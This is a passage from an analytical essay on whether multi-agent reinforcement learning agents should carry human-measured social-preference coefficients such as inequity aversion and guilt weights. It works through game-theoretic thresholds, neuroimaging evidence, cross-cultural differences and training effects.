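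The evidence on using happiness to predict behaviour is mixed. Rutledge and colleagues found that how inequality affected a person's happiness predicted their generosity in a separate dictator game. This supports the idea behind Mehta and Shah's method, although it concerns differences between people and doesn't provide an exchange rate between happiness and money. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated the size of a reward from its probability in a learning task. Behaviour responded to both, but happiness responded only to surprises about probability, the ones that helped people learn. A weight that describes happiness well may therefore not predict choices.

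The value 1.118 may reflect shame as well as guilt, because it comes from a contrast that varies responsibility while keeping the partner's bad outcome the same. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how much harm people caused and how responsible they were for it. Harm had the stronger effect on guilt, while responsibility had the stronger effect on shame.

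### What the scanner contributed

Mehta and Shah call their agents "neurally calibrated", but the weight of 1.118 comes entirely from happiness ratings and records of outcomes. They acknowledge this and note that they have not used the brain measurements. Collecting the same ratings at a desk, without brain imaging, would have produced the same kind of estimate.

Gädeke and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They found that the left anterior insula, which earlier studies had linked to guilt, responded more to a partner's bad outcome when the participant had caused it. In the detailed analysis, this effect appeared in a cluster of 22 voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain), with p = 0.024 after correction for the number of voxels tested in that region.

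A reviewer of Gädeke and colleagues' study objected that the test was somewhat circular, because earlier analyses of the same data had already pointed to the insula. Gädeke and colleagues replied that they had chosen the region because of previous research and had taken its boundaries from a separate anatomical atlas. They also acknowledged that the effect was small. The reviewer was not fully persuaded, but the journal's editors judged the evidence as a whole solid.

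Mehta and Shah propose replacing the ratings with each person's insula response. The method would then use brain data, as its name implies, but the units problem would be worse. A change in blood oxygen has no natural conversion into payoffs, so researchers would still have to find out how much money people give up per unit of response. It is also doubtful whether the scans can show who feels more guilt. Gädeke and colleagues compared each person's brain activity with a published pattern associated with guilt. On average the activity resembled the pattern, but people with a closer resemblance did not show a larger guilt effect in their ratings (correlation −0.06).

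### What a convincing version would need

Mehta and Shah ask a good question, and because they use public data, readers can check the answer. They also limit their claim to games that closely match the human task. To meet that standard, the next experiment should give agents the same pairs of options that people saw and include the Solo condition. It should also score each choice separately, so that an agent gets no credit for choosing the safe option at the right overall rate but in the wrong trials.

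The weight should come from what people give up to protect a partner. Researchers could offer the same lotteries with and without a partner, or let participants pay to compensate someone they had harmed. The 2025 study of guilt and shame measured compensation alongside brain activity, so such a task is practical in a scanner. Collecting more happiness ratings would be slower, because the present regression would need about 6,700 people to distinguish a weight of 1.118 from zero, assuming the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants.

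Researchers should also compare agents that use the measured weight with agents that have a penalty for risk and no guilt, and with agents from a full sweep that includes weights above 1.118. Several training runs at each weight would show how much of a difference is due to chance, and runs at both ends of the weight's confidence interval would show whether the measurement is precise enough to be useful. A weight chosen by a sweep to fit a set of human choices will nearly always match those choices at least as closely as the measured weight does. The measured weight could do better only on choices that weren't used in the sweep, so researchers should estimate it from one group of people or one game and test it on another.

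## Whether agents should have human-sized coefficients

Better experiments could give designers the average person's coefficient in the right units. Designers would still have to decide whether to build that number into an agent, and people who accept the measurement could disagree about that choice.

### Is the average person cooperative enough?

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an inequity-averse agent returns cooperation only if β is at least 0.4. At Nunnari and Pozzi's human mean of 0.331, exploiting a cooperator gives a utility of 3.35 and cooperating gives 3, so if every agent has this β, they all defect.

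Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution has a similar mean, 0.315, but 40% of the people in it have a β of 0.6. If agents drew their coefficients from this distribution and were paired at random, both agents would be above the threshold in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs. Those pairs could sustain cooperation, but no pair could if every agent had the mean coefficient.

In later samples, the mean is off in the opposite direction. The published figures divide people at 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the table gives a range for the share above the threshold.

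| Source of β | Mean | Agents that all have the mean | People with β of 0.4 or more | Random pairs with both above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | 0.32 | defect | 40% | 16% |
| Blanco and colleagues, London | 0.47 | can sustain cooperation | 56–71% | 31–50% |
| Beranek and colleagues, Nottingham | 0.48 | can sustain cooperation | 54–79% | 29–62% |
| Beranek and colleagues, Izmir | 0.59 | can sustain cooperation | 73–84% | 53–71% |

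Fehr and Charness warn that estimates for a "representative agent" typically hide important differences between individuals. They add that selfish players can lead fair-minded ones to act selfishly, and fair-minded players can lead selfish ones to act fairly. Both effects appear in this game.

Suppose two agents choose at the same time and neither knows the other's coefficients. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability q, cooperating is better when

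$$q\,(5\beta-2) > (1-q)(1+5\alpha)$$

The left side is the gain from not exploiting a cooperator, and the right side is the loss from being exploited. An agent with β = 0.6 cooperates only if q is above one half, even if it doesn't mind earning less than its partner. At most 40% of partners drawn from the 1999 distribution would ever cooperate, which is below that threshold, so no agent cooperates, even a fair-minded one.

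If one agent moves first and the other sees its choice, the 40% with a high β will return cooperation. A first mover with α = 0 then expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The 30% with α = 0 are entirely selfish, because Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. The others dislike being behind too much to risk cooperating first. Both agents therefore cooperate in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of pairs, always with a selfish agent moving first and a fair-minded one second.

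The London experiment partially tests whether a distribution predicts people's behavior better than a mean. In its prisoner's dilemma, a second mover should return cooperation if β is above 0.3. The mean of 0.47 implies that everyone would do so, and the distribution implies that 67% would. In fact, 38% did, so the distribution came closer but still overestimated cooperation by 29 percentage points. A full test would train one group of agents with the participants' mean and another with their individual coefficients, then compare both with the participants' own play.

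A rare agent with an extreme coefficient can also affect a group more than agents with average ones. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues found that a single agent strongly averse to being behind could be enough to protect the apples. Fehr and Schmidt gave 10% of people an α of 4, so about 41% of random groups of five would include at least one such person. If every agent had the mean α of 0.85, no group would include one. This comparison ignores the difference in units between α in a one-shot game and α in Harvest. In Cleanup, by contrast, agents averse to being ahead had to make up a large part of the group before it cooperated.

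The size of the group changes the answer as well. In a pair, a person with β = 0.331 who is ahead gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.49. Willis and colleagues estimated that seven agents in Clean Up need a weight of between 0.4 and 0.5 on each of the others, so human concern looks just about sufficient. But the inequity aversion formula divides β among the other players. In a group of seven, an agent ahead of everyone gives each of the other six a weight of only

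$$\frac{\beta}{(N-1)(1-\beta)}=\frac{0.331}{6\times 0.669}\approx 0.08$$

That is about a fifth of what the game requires. Two-player experiments can't show whether people's concern for each person shrinks in this way as the group grows. Researchers could find out by offering the same people choices that affect one, three or six others.

### Human-likeness or welfare

A researcher who wants to simulate a fishing village needs agents that overfish as often as the villagers do, so extra concern for others would make the simulation worse. A designer who wants robots to share a warehouse efficiently has no reason to copy people's selfishness, and can compute the necessary weight from the payoffs. The two aims can conflict. In Mehta and Shah's guilt experiment, the order of the four weights by total reward was exactly the opposite of their order by similarity to people.

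If welfare is the target, a designer may not need a social coefficient. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), Caftory, Zemach and colleagues start with the group outcome they want in Harvest, such as efficiency, equality, sustainability or peace (the share of time that agents are not temporarily removed from the map). A program compares pairs of complete episodes and marks which one did better on that measure. A neural network learns from these comparisons to give a reward for each step, using only what individual agents saw and did. The agents then train on that reward.

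Caftory and colleagues report that their agents came closer to the chosen outcomes than agents with standard rewards did. They describe the work as a proof of concept because they tested it in one game. The method also handles combinations of outcomes, but a designer who wants both equality and efficiency must still decide how much of one to give up for the other.

The case for human-sized coefficients is stronger if agents will work with people, who may find a familiar level of concern easier to understand. The available evidence supports making agents considerate, but not specifically making them human-like. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play a game called Coins with trained agents. A player gains 1 for any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. Some agents had a selfish SVO target of 0° and others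 a prosocial target of 45°. Half of the agents also had each move replaced with another with probability 0.5, to make them seem less competent.

People preferred both kinds of 45° agent, including the erratic one, to both kinds of 0° agent. In the third study, 301 participants each played one round and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Those who saw the agent as warmer were more likely to stay with it, while perceived competence on its own made no clear difference. Perceived warmth and competence together predicted the choice better than the participant's score did.

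McKee and colleagues did not test an agent with average human coefficients, but the payoffs suggest how one would behave. If the agent is ahead and takes a coin that its owner would have missed, its lead grows by 3, so the coin is worth 1 − 3β. The agent should leave it if β is above 1/3. If the owner would otherwise have collected the coin, taking it makes the lead 4 larger than it would have been, and the threshold falls to 1/4. The human mean of 0.331 is between the two thresholds, just below 1/3. Fehr and Charness cite 0.337, just above 1/3, from another version of the same meta-analysis.

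When the same agent is behind, taking a coin narrows the gap, so it takes every coin it can. It would therefore look much like the prosocial agent when ahead and like the selfish agent when behind. People might see this as fair, or they might remember only the coins it took. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that people dislike falling behind an AI more than getting ahead of it, which suggests they might prefer a partner with a higher β and a lower α than the average person has. Such a partner need not be less useful, since in the same study a person working with one considerate agent did as well as, and sometimes better than, a person working with one that maximised performance.

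Another difficulty is that people may not return an agent's concern. According to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people often cooperate less when they know their partner is artificial. A meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), also found that people are less prosocial towards agents than towards other people, although their strategic behaviour in economic games is similar. A coefficient measured between people may therefore be higher than the one people apply to machines, and an agent that copied it could be more generous to its users than they are to it.

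Whether this is a fault depends on the agent's purpose. A care robot should perhaps tolerate some unfairness, while an agent negotiating for a client should not. The review also describes a model by Hintze and Adami in which artificial agents that mimic other players lower the threshold for cooperation in a public goods game. Such agents respond to their partners' behaviour, so a designer would not have to choose between a generous coefficient and a cautious one. But this result comes from a model, not from games with people.

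An experiment could test the argument about partners. People would play the same game with agents that use coefficients measured in humans, with 45° agents, and with agents whose weight maximises total reward. Researchers would record what both players earn and which agents people choose to play with again. If people earned no more with the human-like agents and didn't prefer them, there would be little reason to use human coefficients outside simulation.

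### Whose behaviour counts

There is no single human coefficient to copy, and students, the usual research participants, may be unrepresentative. Fehr and Charness compare studies that used the same test to sort people into preference types. The test classed 29% to 58% of people in five student samples as selfish, but only 5% to 20% in four broad samples from Denmark, Germany and the United States. This seems to conflict with Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, which found no clear difference between students and other adults. The results may differ because the test records whether people give others' payoffs a positive or negative weight, while the meta-analysis averages the size of the weight.

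The broad samples also differ from one another. In a German sample, 65% of people were inequality averse and 13% were altruistic, while in the Danish sample 23% were inequality averse and 47% were altruistic. When inequality-averse people are behind, they want others to lose, but altruists don't. In Harvest, a group of agents with the German mix of preferences might protect the apples by fining greedy agents, while a group with the Danish mix would have to rely more on restraint.

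Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, argue that an AI system should learn the values of the community it works in, as a child does. They recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a version of Overcooked. Each player could give onions to a computer-controlled cook with a worse kitchen, but doing so left less time for their own soups. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from each group's play. The function inferred from Latino participants' play gave more value to leaving an onion for the other cook.

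The experiment shows that the method can detect a difference between groups. It is weaker evidence that a group label identifies the values an agent should have. The standard deviations within the groups were 0.28 and 0.21, at least twice the gap between the groups, and a model with gender, age, race and political orientation explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. The difference between the groups was statistically clear only in the first round. Participants who had received onions from a helpful bot also shared about twice as much afterwards. An agent that learned from these participants would learn their reaction to how they had just been treated, along with any lasting values.

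People also disagree about which inequality is unfair. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which players invested money at a randomly assigned return of either 2 or 4, then divided the joint proceeds. Suppose one player invests 100 at the high return and produces 400, while the other invests 50 at the low return and produces 100. Strict egalitarians would give each player 250. Those who reward effort but not luck would divide the money in proportion to investment, giving 333 and 167. Libertarians would let each player keep what they produced. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 44% of participants were strict egalitarians, 38% rewarded effort but not luck, and 18% were libertarians.

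If β multiplies the distance from a fair share, a libertarian with a high β would feel no guilt about keeping the 400, while an egalitarian with the same β would feel guilty about having 150 points too many. Similarly, two populations with the same measured β could want agents in Cleanup to follow different rules about whether an agent that has cleaned the river deserves more apples.

Even within one population, people's choices may not reflect their values. Some of McKee and colleagues' participants took coins from the kind agents and then wrote that they felt bad about it. A coefficient estimated from their choices would make an agent exploit kind partners too, even though the participants seem to regret doing so. The objection to using their regrets instead is that they could feel bad without giving anything up. Someone who always exploits partners and always regrets it still takes their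 coins. But if the aim is to decide how an agent should behave rather than to predict people, there is a reasonable case for giving weight to what people think of their choices afterwards.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, offer a way to act when people disagree about ethics. Each moral theory gets its own reward function and a credence, the degree of belief that the theory is right. The simplest method weights each theory's reward by its credence and adds the results, but this gives more influence to theories that use larger numbers. One remedy they propose, variance voting, divides each theory's scores for the available actions by how much those scores typically vary. A designer could do the same for populations, giving each its own reward function.

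This solves part of the units problem, but somebody still has to set the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders, which requires deciding who counts as a stakeholder. No measurement can settle which people an agent ought to resemble. Researchers could test how much the choice matters by training groups of agents with coefficients from different populations, in the game where the agents will be used. If all the groups behave alike, the choice hardly matters; otherwise, the designer has a good reason to ask the people the agents will affect.

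### Does the number survive training?

A coefficient measured in a one-shot game may have a different effect in an agent that learns over thousands of steps. An argument in the supplement to Hughes and colleagues' paper shows how much depends on the running totals of reward. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns d per step and a cooperator earns c, which is less. If a share f of a large group cooperates, the defector's average lead is f(d − c), and its reward after the penalty is

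$$d-\beta f(d-c)$$

This is below c only if βf is greater than 1. Hughes and colleagues require only a positive coefficient, but β must exceed 1 even when everyone else cooperates. Someone with a β above 1 would throw money away just to reduce their lead over others, and Fehr and Schmidt exclude such people from their model.

The running totals can compensate for a small β. If a defector keeps earning more at every step, its lead in the totals grows to 1/(1 − γλ) times its lead from a single step. Cooperation is then better once f, the share of cooperators, exceeds (1 − γλ)/β. The table shows this threshold for the tuned β of 0.05 and for the human mean.

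| Fading factor γλ | Cooperators needed, β = 0.05 | Cooperators needed, β = 0.331 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no running total) | impossible | impossible |
| 0.9 | impossible | 30% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 3% |

If a designer copied the human β exactly but chose the fading factor by hand, much of the result would still depend on that choice.

The discount factor matters too, because agents that will meet again have another reason to cooperate. Suppose two inequity-averse agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Cooperation is stable if

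$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ 5-5\beta+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta\ \ge\ \frac{2-4\gamma}{5(1-\gamma)}$$

Here γ is the discount factor from one meeting to the next. At γ = 0 this gives the familiar threshold of 0.4. The mean human coefficient is enough once γ reaches 0.15, and above 0.5 the agents need no social term. So average people are too selfish for this game only if they hardly care about the next meeting.

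Learning agents may not find this solution. Madhushani and colleagues used the same payoffs in a game where two agents gather resources and meet repeatedly. Meetings are at least 21 steps apart, so a discount factor of 0.99 per step would be at most 0.81 per meeting. With 200 steps between meetings, the discount factor per meeting would be 0.13, and the human mean would again be slightly too low. Their selfish agents learned to defect unconditionally. The agents with various SVO angles also learned only unconditional strategies, some cooperating and others defecting, so a selfish newcomer did best by defecting against all of them. If we assume that agents will punish defection, we can therefore predict cooperation that training doesn't produce.

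*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) found a similar gap between objective and result in a game where two players gain by coordinating but prefer different ways of doing so. Some agents trained to maximise the players' total welfare learned the more equal outcome instead of the one with the highest total. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalty, its benefit disappeared, even though the coefficient was unchanged.

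None of these experiments holds a coefficient fixed while changing the learning algorithm. Hughes and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues chose similar penalties for Cleanup, but neither group tested its penalty under the other's algorithm.

A direct test could use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the thresholds are known. Researchers would train agents with β at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, using several algorithms, discount factors and fading factors, and record how often they cooperate. Madhushani and colleagues' angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° are all far from 33.7°, where cooperation becomes dominant in the one-shot game, so values closer to a threshold would be more informative. If cooperation began near the calculated threshold under every algorithm, a designer could take a human coefficient and convert it for the discounting and fading in use. If the value varied by algorithm, the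 designer would have to start from the human coefficient and adjust it until the agents behaved like people.
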